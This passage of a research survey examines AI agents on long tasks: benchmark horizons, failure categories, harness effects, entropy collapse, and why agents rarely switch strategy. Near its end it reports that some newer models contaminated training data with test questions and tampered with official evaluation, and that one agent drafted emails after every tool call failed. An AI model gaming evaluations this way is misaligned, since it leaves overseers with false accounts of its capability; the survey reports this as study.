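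Naam also argues that horizons on real work are growing much more slowly than the forecasts. OpenAI's figures for tasks of two to four hours don't clearly support this. The odds of success rose from 0.30 in March to 0.85 in October, a factor of about 2.9. On GPT-5's curve, each doubling of task length divides the odds by about 1.8, so the improvement corresponds to nearly two doublings of the horizon in seven months, about what METR's doubling time implies. However, this calculation uses a slope from an older model and a different set of tasks, and Naam's claim concerns 80% success between June and October. Whether horizons on real work are growing more slowly therefore remains open, though the difference in level is much better supported.

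### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize, tests how well an agent adapts to unfamiliar rules more than how well it handles long tasks. It places the agent in turn-based games without instructions. The agent must try actions to learn what the controls do and what the goal is, then plan how to reach the goal and revise the plan as it learns more. Rewards are sparse, but people can solve all the games.

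When ARC Prize launched the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1%. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, became the first model to reach 100%, as TecStudio reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). It did so in the adapted setup and scored 70.3% in the standard one.

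GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize found that the agent wrote down each game's rules in its own shorthand, then used these notes to track the situation and plan its moves. The best agents can therefore build a usable model of a small, unfamiliar world and plan within it, at least when the rules are as clean as those of a puzzle game.

### Where long runs break down

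A success rate does not show why an agent failed. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called HORIZON to study this. It defines a task's intrinsic horizon as the smallest number of actions that would complete it. For example, buying wireless headphones for under $200 on a shopping site takes at least eight actions. If an agent spends 50 actions on such a task, it is struggling, but the task is still short.

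The researchers lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps, such as permission checks, or by joining several tasks into one. They tested GPT-5-mini and Claude-4-Sonnet on more than 700 tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, and recorded over 3,100 runs. As tasks got longer, success rates tended to hold steady or decline slowly at first, then drop sharply. The drop came very early in website tasks and much later in operating system and database tasks. Except in the robot tasks, the gap between the two models' success rates narrowed once both were failing.

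A late, sharp drop in success suggests that added subtasks become riskier as the run gets longer, perhaps partly because joined tasks need extra steps for switching and checking. If each subtask instead had a constant 80% chance of success, the overall rate would be 80%, 64%, 51% and 41% for one to four subtasks, with the largest loss at the start. The late drop doesn't contradict METR's flatter curve, because METR compares tasks of many different kinds, whereas Wang and colleagues lengthened tasks of the same kind.

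The researchers sorted the failures into seven categories:

| Category | Typical failure |
|---|---|
| Environment | The agent misses an error message or a change in its surroundings |
| Instruction | It misreads an instruction, or guesses at a vague one |
| Planning error | It chooses a bad plan or order, such as deleting a backup before the data transfer is complete |
| History error accumulation | It builds on an earlier mistake |
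| False assumption | It acts on an unchecked belief, such as that it owns certain files |
| Catastrophic forgetting | It ignores an early instruction that is still in its context |
| Memory limitation | It loses information that no longer fits in its context |

The first four categories made up 72.5% of the failures. Planning errors are especially damaging because they often come early, and if the agent never revisits the plan, every later step builds on the mistake. Catastrophic forgetting is surprising because the forgotten instruction is still in the agent's context. For example, an agent told never to touch a company's payment records may propose a change to them much later.

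A language model assigned these labels, and it agreed well with a human annotator on 40 failed runs (a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Two human experts agreed less with each other (0.61), so the boundaries between categories are somewhat unclear. Wang and colleagues conclude that stronger base models alone are unlikely to solve these problems. Their experiment can't establish this because it covered only two models from 2025, one of them a small version, and did not vary model size systematically. Newer models may fail later or in different ways.

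### Specialists and generalists in Pokémon

The Pokémon games let us compare language models with agents trained for a single task. In *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train an agent on a game that takes tens of thousands of steps. The agent completed the first several hours of play, including a maze-like cave and the first gym leader, a boss who gives the player a badge when defeated. To get that far, it needed extra rewards that the researchers designed for intermediate progress, and their experiments revealed weaknesses in those rewards.

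The PokéAgent Challenge (March 2026) covered Pokémon battles and speedruns, which are attempts to progress through the game as fast as possible. Specialist reinforcement learning methods beat general language models. Specialists can practise one game at length, while a general model has to work out how to play during the run.

The language models in that comparison date from before March 2026. *SpeedrunBench* (2026), published in October, tests newer models on Pokémon Blue, which is very similar to Pokémon Red. Three models earned the first badge, and a fourth, Kimi K3, got stuck long before that point.

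| Player | Game frames to the first badge | Compared with the record |
|---|---|---|
| Human record | about 40,435 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160,021 | 4.0 times as long |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 283,474 | 7.0 times as long |
| Grok 4.6 | 477,140 | 11.8 times as long |

A test that recorded only whether a model earned the badge would give these three the same score. The comparison with a world record is demanding because record holders rehearse a route many times. But the models' training data almost certainly included guides to this famous game, so a lack of information about what to do next is unlikely to explain their slow progress. Carrying out a known plan efficiently seems to be a separate difficulty.

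### The harness or the model?

Most of these scores measure a model and its harness together. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, reports that the harness often limits how long a task an agent can complete, and that the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness. It describes separating the contributions of the two as an unsolved measurement problem.

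*PokéChamp* (2025), an older example, shows how much a harness can contribute. Its harness for Pokémon battles uses a language model within a search over possible moves and the opponent's replies. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, it won 64% of its games against the strongest earlier language-model bot, which ran on the much more capable GPT-4o.

ARC Prize's results allow a closer look because they cover the same model in two harnesses. The standard one carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The adapted one also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that outsiders can't read, and condenses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra's scores varied with the amount of reasoning it was set to do at each step:

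| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning helped a great deal in the standard harness but made almost no difference in the adapted one. A likely explanation is that extra reasoning lets a model reconstruct some of the earlier reasoning it has lost.

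*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) overstates the harness's role. The adapted harness supplies no rules or moves, and the reasoning it preserves is the model's own. If ARC Prize's standard setup stayed broadly the same after March, the rise from under 1% to 62.7% is mostly due to better models, and preserved reasoning accounts for the remaining 36 points at maximum effort. The two contributions also depend on each other, since preserved reasoning is useful only if it was sound.

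A well-designed system can score well without a frontier company's model. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using an open-source system that runs offline. This is slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's score in the standard harness, but the comparison is only approximate because the competition was a separate evaluation.

### Training on similar tasks

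High scores may also reflect practice on similar problems. *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR's tasks are mostly coding tasks, the area AI companies concentrate on. Companies can generate many coding problems with automatic checks and use them for reinforcement learning. An agent trained this way has real coding skill, but its time horizon in software predicts little about how well it will handle equally long tasks in other fields.

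Some scores are inflated more directly. Chen and colleagues cite studies of SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix reported bugs in real software. These studies found that a substantial share of the apparent successes came from weak checks or from answers leaked into the training data.

Memorised answers are less likely to explain scores on ARC-AGI-3, because ARC Prize tests models on unpublished games. Developers could still train a model on similar games. Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, called the result impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* but said the key open question was whether the ability is robust. A direct test of robustness would change the type of environment while keeping the difficulty for people the same, then compare how much each model's score falls.

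OpenAI's research tasks come closer to such a test than most benchmarks do, because staff assigned them to get work done that they needed. The success rate on these tasks doubled within seven months, so the recent gains extend beyond benchmarks. The gap between monitoring and inference code (79% against about 25%) also shows that a single average reveals little about any particular long task.

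## Why do agents keep to a strategy that has stopped working?

An agent may keep to a failing strategy because training has almost eliminated the alternatives, because every small change makes its results worse, because it does not detect that its situation has changed, or because its objective makes the losses from switching appear to outweigh the gains. These causes can act together, and each needs a different remedy.

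### Rare strategies hardly improve

Policy-gradient learning strengthens only what the agent tries. Suppose an agent chooses between a familiar strategy with average return R_A and an alternative with average return R_B, and picks the alternative with probability p. Its expected return is J = (1 − p)R_A + pR_B. With the usual logistic formula, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), the gradient for the parameter θ is

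dJ/dθ = p(1 − p)(R_B − R_A).

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.001 at p = 0.001, so the gradient toward the better strategy is about 250 times smaller. The table shows how long the agent takes to reach p = 0.5 if the alternative earns 1 more per episode, the step size is 0.1, and the gradient is exact.

| Starting probability of the better strategy | p(1 − p) | Updates to reach 50% |
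|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | about 130 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | about 1,080 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | about 10,100 |

Real agents have to estimate the gradient from their own attempts. If an agent tries the better strategy with probability p = 0.001 on each attempt and makes 16 attempts per update, more than 98% of updates include no attempt at that strategy, so they carry no information about it.

With three or more options, an agent can also shift toward a mediocre option instead of the best one. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, write the push on each option as its probability times its advantage, which is the amount by which its reward exceeds the policy's average. In an example they use, three options pay 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and the agent starts by choosing them with probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%. The average reward is 0.149, so the push is 0.01 × 0.851, or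 0.0085, on the best option and 0.05 × 0.751, or 0.038, on the second-best. The agent therefore moves to the second-best option and needs more than 7,000 updates to get away from it. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), which introduced the example, shows that if the 1% and 5% are swapped, the agent gets close to the best policy within 100 updates.

### Entropy collapse in language models

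The same formula explains why reinforcement learning can make a language model less varied even when its strategies are equally good. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A in 40% of its attempts and by method B in 10%, and fails in the rest. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average reward is 0.5 and both methods have an advantage of 0.5. The push on A is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and the push on B is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so training favors A only because the model already used it more.

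d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, measured this effect on problems with several verifiably different solutions. Before reinforcement learning, the small model Qwen2.5-3B solved 73 of 128 Python test problems in more than one way. After training, the number fell to as low as 22. When the researchers stored one example of each solution the model had found and rehearsed them all equally often, both accuracy and variety improved, which supports the explanation. They also gave GPT-5.6 Sol 128 graph-colouring problems, eight times each. All 1,024 answers were correct, but they contained an average of only 1.16 different colourings per problem. There is no comparison with the same model before reinforcement learning, so this result does not show how much of the narrowness came from it.

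In *EliteReplay*, Moussa, Lee and Kumar (2026) found a similar loss in a model that writes database queries. Four existing training methods raised its first-try accuracy from 25% to more than 50%, but the model kept only 34% to 39% of the correct strategies it had used before. In some cases it settled on an approach that had once been rare, so training does not always preserve the strategy the model originally favoured.

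Researchers usually track the loss of variety through entropy, and call a rapid fall toward zero entropy collapse. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a mathematics model whose entropy started at about 0.25, dropped sharply within the first 50 training steps, and soon reached almost zero. Entropy falls when training reinforces a token that was already likely, and rises when it reinforces an unlikely one. Likely tokens come up far more often, so the decreases outweigh the increases. Entropy fell more slowly in a search agent described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps.

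Some loss of entropy is a normal part of learning, because an agent that has found a good answer should give it more often. *No Free Lunch* (2025) reports that Cui and colleagues fitted the formula R = −a·exp(H) + b to such training runs, where R is performance, H is entropy, and a and b are constants. In this formula, performance rises as entropy falls, up to a maximum of b − a at zero entropy. An early collapse in entropy therefore limits what further training can achieve. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that methods that keep entropy higher have improved both final results and the learning of later tasks.

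However, entropy is an imperfect measure of strategic variety. A model can phrase the same idea in many ways, and *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) points out that methods that act on individual tokens cannot detect whether two answers use different strategies. *RAGEN-2* (2026) describes agents whose reasoning looks varied on any one input but hardly depends on the input. Such an agent could have high entropy and still respond to a changed situation with its old routine.

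### Better strategies on the far side of worse ones

In the examples so far, the gradient eventually leads to the best strategy, even if slowly. But if a switch requires several changes at once, the gradient can point away from that strategy.

Suppose an agent in a survival game first builds a farm or makes a sword, and later lives on the grassland or underground. Farming on the grassland earns 6, and going underground with a sword earns 10. The other two combinations earn nothing. If the agent makes the two choices independently, choosing the sword with probability q and the underground with the same probability, its expected return is 6(1 − q)² + 10q².

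| Probability q of each new choice | Expected return | |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 | ████████████ |
| 20% | 4.2 | ████████ |
| 40% | 3.8 | ████████ |
| 60% | 4.6 | █████████ |
| 80% | 6.6 | █████████████ |
| 100% | 10.0 | ████████████████████ |

The return is lowest at q = 37.5%. Below that, a small increase in q lowers the return, so learning pushes the agent back to farming, and more training only makes it farm more reliably. Farming is a local optimum, a strategy that is better than all similar strategies but worse than some very different one. Checking whether it had a sword before deciding where to live would help the agent, but it would still have to learn to use the sword. Making a sword lowers its return until it goes underground in more than 60% of the episodes in which it has one.

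The early Craftax agents that learned to stay out of the dungeons were probably stuck at a local optimum, because going in unprepared was worse than staying out. *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces* (2025) proves that for a simple policy trained on recorded data, the number of local optima can grow exponentially with the number of actions, even if there is only one situation and rewards are not random.

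Occasional random actions rarely carry an agent through a stretch of lower reward to a better strategy, because the agent returns to its old strategy at the next step. In *When Should Agents Explore?*, Pîslar, Szepesvari and colleagues (2021) compare this to learning to ride a bicycle by turning a pedal once every few minutes. Their agents alternated several times within an episode between exploring for many steps in a row and pursuing reward. Across seven Atari games, this worked better on average than exploring one step at a time or for whole episodes.

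### Recognising that something has changed

An agent that knows a better strategy must still work out when to use it. Suppose a tool succeeds 90% of the time when it is sound and 20% of the time when it is broken. A failure is 8 times as likely with a broken tool (80% versus 10%), so by Bayes' rule each failure multiplies the odds that the tool is broken by 8. If the agent starts with a 1% probability that the tool is broken, the odds are 1 to 99. Three failures in a row raise them to 512 to 99, a probability of about 84%.

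| Failures in a row | Starting from 1% | Starting from 0.01% | Starting from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 2 | 39% | 0.6% | 0 |
| 3 | 84% | 5% | 0 |
| 5 | 99.7% | 77% | 0 |

One success divides the odds that the tool is broken by 4.5, so after three failures and one success the probability is only 53%. An agent can therefore keep relying on a partly working tool for a long time.

An agent trained only with tools that never break in effect starts with zero probability that a tool is broken, and no run of failures can raise it. Every failure during its training was bad luck, and the right response was always to try again. A neural network does not literally apply Bayes' rule, but this training does not teach it to distinguish a broken tool from a working one that failed by chance. Language models are trained on text that mentions broken tools, so their starting probability is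 unlikely to be exactly zero.

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) suggests that some models can switch strategies but do not do so by default. Agents handled scheduling requests with three groups of interchangeable tools, and the group that worked changed without notice. After a change to a group that had never worked before, DeepSeek-V4-Pro called no working tool in 36% of turns. The figure fell to zero with an added instruction to reuse whatever worked last and change groups after a failure. The same instruction did not help MiMo-V2.5, whose figure rose from 34% to 44%. The comparison is small, with eight runs per model under the added instruction.

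Training can also make an agent less responsive to explicit signs of change. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained models to imitate recorded actions, then changed only the task description. For example, the task might now ask for a red product when the recorded action was to select a blue one. In most settings, the longer the models had trained, the more often they repeated the recorded action. They also paid less attention to the task description and more to the current observation. In the training data, the recorded action had always suited the task, so a model could often predict it from the observation alone. The only model trained with reinforcement learning changed in the same way.

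Agents can't detect some changes unless they try something different. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) tested agents in a maze where lava was deadly at first and later became safe, which opened a shortcut. Dreamer, an agent that learns a world model, never found the shortcut, although two other agents did. When the change affected which key opened a door, Dreamer adapted faster than both. The key change blocked the old strategy, whereas the long way around the lava still led to the goal.

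### The price of switching

An agent that discounts future rewards may have a reason to keep its current strategy even if it knows about a better one. Suppose its current strategy earns 1 per step indefinitely, and an alternative would earn 1.5 per step, but only after k steps of preparation that earn nothing. With discount factor γ, staying is worth 1/(1 − γ) and switching is worth 1.5γᵏ/(1 − γ), so switching is better only if γᵏ is greater than 2/3. The agent should therefore accept at most 40 steps of preparation with γ = 0.99, and at most 405 with γ = 0.999. If it added up its rewards over 10,000 steps without discounting, up to 3,333 steps of preparation would be worthwhile.

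An agent that keeps to its old strategy because it discounts future rewards is correctly pursuing its objective, and better exploration would not change its choice. Discounting is a weaker explanation when the old strategy earns nothing, because any later reward is then an improvement unless the switch itself brings losses.

Agents that do not discount future rewards can face a similar obstacle, because a new strategy usually works badly at first. A strategy that could eventually score 90 might score 60 on its first trial, and an agent that judges it by that trial would go back to a well-tuned strategy that scores 65.

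### Underthinking

Reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long chain of thought before they answer, often have the opposite fault of abandoning promising ideas too early. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this underthinking in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*. In the models they studied, wrong answers contained 418% more switches between ideas than right ones. One response had a workable idea within its first 411 tokens, then went through 24 more ideas and ended with a guess after 7,681 tokens.

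Hard problems could cause both the switching and the errors, so the researchers asked two other models whether each abandoned idea could have led to the right answer. More than 70% of the wrong answers contained at least one idea that this method approved. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the method also approved about 18% of bad ideas when it was checked. If those mistakes were independent, the method would have an 87% chance of approving at least one idea in an answer with ten bad ones.

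Experiments that change how often a model switches ideas give better evidence. Wang and colleagues cut the odds of words that signal a switch, such as "alternatively", to about a twentieth during the first 600 tokens of each idea. Accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 38.3% to 44.1% for QwQ-32B-Preview, and from 73.8% to 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model.

Suppressing all switches is less reliable than suppressing them selectively. *SteadyThought* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that blocks words that signal reconsideration throughout the answer. Average accuracy fell by 3.0 and 3.9 percentage points in two models and rose by less than one point in two others. The researchers then made each model finish the ideas it had abandoned and trained it to persist with those that led to the right answer. All four models became more accurate, by 1.9 to 4.0 points,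 and wrote 19% to 35% less.

This training did not make the models more likely to stick with a wrong idea. When Peng and colleagues forced two of them to start from one, the training raised the share of correct answers from 13% to 20% in the smaller model and from 24% to 27% in the larger. Most attempts still failed, perhaps partly because problems that invite a wrong start are harder. The same model can therefore abandon good ideas too early and also fail to recover from bad ones.

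Underthinking can also occur alongside entropy collapse. Entropy collapse reduces the variety between separate attempts at a problem, while underthinking means abandoning ideas too early within one attempt. A model with both could run through the same series of half-finished ideas every time.

### Persistence and flexibility

The example of the unreliable tool shows why no fixed amount of persistence is best. If an agent replaces a tool after a set number of consecutive failures, a low number makes it discard tools that still work, and a high number makes it keep using broken ones.

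| Failures in a row before switching | Average uses before it discards a sound tool | Average uses before it discards a broken tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 110 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 1,110 | 4.8 |

If tools break about once in 200 uses, an agent that switches at the first failure makes about 20 needless switches for every necessary one. An agent that waits for three failures makes about one needless switch for every five or six necessary ones, but it uses each broken tool a few more times. Waiting is less useful if switching takes little effort, if tools break often, or if a failure does serious damage.

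How much an agent can learn from a single failure also matters. *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior* (2025) describes a task in which one of two options always gave a reward and the other never did, until the two were swapped. A single missing reward was therefore proof of a swap. People switched after 96% of unrewarded choices, but macaques switched after only 71%.

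An agent with a value function can look for a similar signal in its own predictions. Pîslar and colleagues compared the return their agent had predicted several steps earlier with the rewards it had collected since then plus the return it now predicted. Ignoring discounting, if the agent had predicted 8 points, then collected 1 and now predicted 2 more, it was 5 points short. A large gap in either direction triggered a period of exploration. The agent adjusted the threshold to maintain a target rate of switching, and in some versions it also learned which target rate earned the most reward. The learned rate suits the games the agent trained on, but it may be too low for tasks where strategies fail more often, or too high where they fail less often.

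## How often do agents change strategy when they should?

Language-model agents seldom change strategy on their own, even when a better one is available. In the largest direct measurement, only 2.1% of consecutive experiments differed in strategy. The same kinds of models can do well on simple rule-switching tests, and some switch readily when a person tells them exactly what to do, so the low rate is not due to a general inability to switch.

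### Agents that train other models

Lim and colleagues measured how often agents change strategy when they should, using PostTrainBench, a benchmark that gives an agent ten hours and one graphics processor to improve a small language model's score on one test. The agent decides how to train the model, writes the code, launches training runs and checks the results. The researchers analysed 1,338 attempts across seven tests, four small models and three harnesses.

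They found 74 strategy changes among 3,557 pairs of consecutive training runs, not counting changes to settings such as the learning rate. Of these, 35 were changes in the training algorithm, 38 in the source of the data and one in the sequence of training stages. The 35 algorithm changes came from only 16 attempts, and 15 of those changes were returns to supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers.

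The true rate is probably a little higher, because the researchers could identify the source of the training data in only 1,401 of the pairs. If all 38 data changes fall within those pairs, the rate of data changes is 2.7% instead of 1.1%, and the overall rate is still below 4%.

| Harness | Most common first strategy | Share of attempts starting with it | Strategy changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Full fine-tuning | 72% | 54 of 1,203 (4.5%) |
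| Codex CLI | Parameter-efficient fine-tuning | 90% | 15 of 943 (1.6%) |
| OpenCode | Full fine-tuning | 66% | 5 of 1,411 (0.4%) |

Full fine-tuning updates all of a model's weights, while parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of added weights. An agent's initial choice between them depended much more on the agent than on the task. In all 28 combinations of test and small model, Claude Code chose full fine-tuning more often than Codex CLI did. These results are grouped by harness, so they do not show whether an agent's default comes from the harness or from the language model inside it.

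An agent that rarely changes strategy may be right not to. Claude Code never changed strategy on a test of calling software functions, and since it averaged a score of 0.86, that may well have been right. AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, is a clearer case because final scores stayed close to zero, so the agents had good reason to try something else. Claude Code changed strategy in 10.6% of pairs there, Codex CLI in 2.5% and OpenCode in 0.5%.

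### Advice, computation and instructions

Lim and colleagues ran further experiments with Claude Code and Opus 4.6 to find out what would make an agent switch strategies. The agent had to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model for school mathematics (GSM8K), Python programming (HumanEval) or competition mathematics (AIME 2025).

In one experiment, the agent received a journal for its results, a library of practical advice and an evaluator, which was a second copy of Opus 4.6 that examined each trained model and made suggestions. With these aids, the agent closed 75% of the gap between the untrained model and its developer's finished version, compared with 49% without them. But it used the help only to improve its existing strategy. It carried out all 22 suggestions about execution and none of the 21 that called for a different strategy. In the Python task, the evaluator recommended reinforcement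 learning in 11 of 14 rounds. The agent wrote the code for it but never ran it, and instead trained 14 variants by supervised fine-tuning.

The evaluator and the agent were the same model, so the model could evidently identify the alternative and detect that the current approach had stalled, yet it did not switch when acting as the agent. The count of 0 out of 21 is weaker evidence than it looks, because each test was run only once and repeated suggestions were counted separately, so about half of the 21 cases involve the same piece of advice.

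The agent also used extra computation to refine its first strategy. On GSM8K, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the tokens it used, and the remaining 11 million tokens added only 2.1 points. On AIME 2025, the agent solved one more problem with 14 million additional tokens, which could be chance. The researchers tracked scores as token use grew and did not vary the amount of reasoning separately, so more reasoning when choosing a strategy might still help.

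Human advice before training changed the strategy but did not make the agent more flexible. A reviewer told the agent to spend most of its AIME budget on reinforcement learning. The agent did so, and dropped a preliminary stage after finding that the model didn't need it. It then kept to reinforcement learning as firmly as it had to its own defaults. Most of the later training runs scored zero, but the agent didn't go back to its best version or reconsider the approach.

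Instructions given in the middle of a run had more effect. For each test, the researchers restarted the agent from an intermediate point in one completed run, with the same time remaining. In one restart, they told it to switch to a named alternative that included reinforcement learning. In another, they asked it to reconsider its strategy without naming an alternative.

| Test | Original run | Restart: "reconsider" | Restart: named alternative |
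|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 47.8% | 48.0% | 65.2% |
| HumanEval | 52.0% | 31.7% | 62.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 2 of 30 |

The named alternative gained 17.44 points on GSM8K and 10.8 points on HumanEval. The difference on AIME is too small to mean much. When asked only to reconsider, the agent kept supervised fine-tuning all three times.

These comparisons show that a better strategy was available, but they probably exaggerate the benefit of an instruction. The researchers chose the restart points and the alternatives after seeing how the runs ended. The GSM8K run was also unusually weak, and even the redirected agent finished well below the 77.3% average of three other runs with the same aids. A second attempt at a weak run would often do better by luck alone. But the restarts that kept the old strategy were also second attempts, and they did not clearly improve on either GSM8K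 or HumanEval. The change of strategy is therefore a more likely cause of the improvement than luck, although there was only one restart of each kind per test.

The controlled experiments also leave out newer models. In preliminary trials, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 either gave very uneven results or contaminated their training data, for example with test questions. Fable 5's best Python run scored 54.3%, compared with an average of 32.0% for Opus 4.6 without aids, but some of its other runs tampered with the official evaluation. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how readily the strongest agents of late 2026 change strategy.

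### Tools that stop working without notice

Trying a new training strategy can take hours, but in Ye's scheduling test an agent could always try another tool group with one call. In runs of up to 90 requests, only one of the three tool groups worked at a time. Calls to a broken tool failed without an explanation. The working group changed after request 15 and could change again after requests 40 and 65. At the two later points, Ye split each run into versions in which the working group changed back to an earlier one, changed to another, or stayed the same as a control.

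The test's accuracy measure starts from the share of the agent's calls that go to the working group in each stretch after a possible change. It then multiplies these shares:

Φ = s₁ × s₂ × s₃

An agent with a share of 90% in all three stretches scores 0.73. An agent that splits its calls equally between the working group and one broken group has a share of 50% in each stretch and scores only 0.125. It may still complete every request, because that part of the task needs only one successful call to a working tool. Low accuracy can therefore mean that an agent is stuck with a broken tool, or only that it tries several tools every time.

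GPT-5.5's low average accuracy (0.14) reflects a habit of spreading calls across groups more than a failure to switch. It completed every request after the working group first changed back to an earlier one, and 87% of requests after the first change to a group that had never worked before. Even in the control version, where nothing changed, only 52% of its calls went to the working group.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro got stuck more often. Its accuracy was 0.82 in the control version and 0.38 after a change to an unfamiliar group. In one run it settled on the first group at the start and ignored both later changes. When all its calls failed, it noted this, took possible meeting times from a different tool and drafted the email anyway. It did the same for the next 24 requests.

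Ye also measured accuracy under the instruction to change groups after a failure, which included a warning against mixing them.

| Model | Accuracy by default | Accuracy with the instruction | Requests completed by default after the first change to an unfamiliar group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 | 66% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 | 39% |
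| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 60% |

The two more capable models followed the instruction, and the other two hardly changed. Part of GPT-5.5's improvement must come from making fewer unnecessary calls, since it had rarely lost track of the working group before. The instruction also spells out the behaviour that the accuracy measure rewards. The instruction suits this test because a failure always means the whole group is broken, which is not true of tools that sometimes fail by chance.

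The way a harness describes its tools also affects how an agent uses them. In a related test, Ye gave GPT-5.5 five groups of cloud-storage tools. It called all five groups per request when they were presented as parts of one service, but only about one when they were presented as rival providers. Calling several groups takes more time and money but protects against silent failures, so the better habit depends on how reliable the tools are.

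### Conflicting results from card sorting

Ye's test adapts the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which psychologists have used since the 1940s to measure mental flexibility. A person matches cards by colour, shape or number without knowing which rule applies, and learns after each card only whether the match was right. Later the rule changes without warning, and an inflexible person keeps sorting by the old one.

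Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about language models on this test. *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (Hao, Alexandre and Yu, 2025) reported model scores near or above those of 30 healthy adults. *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) found that six open models did far worse than people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

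| Study | Models | Step-by-step reasoning | Result with text cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.6 to 5.0 rules completed (people: 4.7) |
| Hao and colleagues | The same three | No | 0.3 to 0.5 rules completed |
| de Langis and colleagues | Six open models, 7 to 72 billion parameters | No | 27% to 44% of cards correct (people: 70% to 80%) |
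| Haznitrama and colleagues | Ten newer reasoning models | Yes | Best models match or exceed people |

The results conflict mostly because the models could reason before answering in some tests but not in others. Hao and colleagues tested the same three models with and without step-by-step reasoning, and without it the models failed almost completely. The good scores probably don't come from memory of a famous test, because the pattern was similar when the researchers replaced the cards with descriptions of alien planetary systems. de Langis and colleagues deliberately left out reasoning because the original test asks people to answer quickly. Their models were also smaller or older than the best available, but Hao and colleagues' comparison suggests that this mattered less than the lack of reasoning.

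The poor scores are also weak evidence about switching itself. A random choice among the four options would be right 25% of the time, and the models in de Langis and colleagues' experiment did not become more accurate the longer a rule stayed in force. They had not worked out the current rule, so they could hardly have been clinging to it when it changed. Similarly, in the tool test, MiMo-V2.5 had clearly settled on the working group before the second change in only 2 of 16 runs.

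Newer models make a different mistake. Haznitrama and colleagues found that weaker models struggled when the cards were images, and that most of their errors came after they had found the right rule, when they drifted away from it or went back to a rule the feedback had already excluded. Automatic notes on the current guess and recent feedback seemed to help, although the evidence was borderline even in the hardest image condition (p = 0.052).

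Changing strategy is still much easier in card sorting than in most real work. There are only three or four possible rules, feedback follows every choice, and trying another rule takes no extra effort. Finding the current rule is the whole task. An agent that trains a model has to write new code before it can try another strategy, and a bad score may be due to a bug instead of the strategy. Even scores on other switching tests may be hard to predict from card sorting. Across the ten models Haznitrama and colleagues tested, results on the harder text version correlated at only 0.24 with results on a test of switching tasks within a conversation, which is far from statistically significant with so few models.

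### Simplified Atari games

Agents trained from scratch can fail even when a change makes their task easier. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) trained or collected agents that play the original Atari games well, then tested them on modified versions without further training. In one version of Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, all the cars stand still. A version of Kangaroo removes the monkeys and the coconuts they throw.

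The scores of IMPALA, a widely used reinforcement learning method, fell by more than half in 10 of 15 games after a single modification to each game. The other standard methods generally did worse. About 130 people also played one modified game each. Their scores rose in 13 games, fell slightly in one, and fell clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the modification changed the maze.

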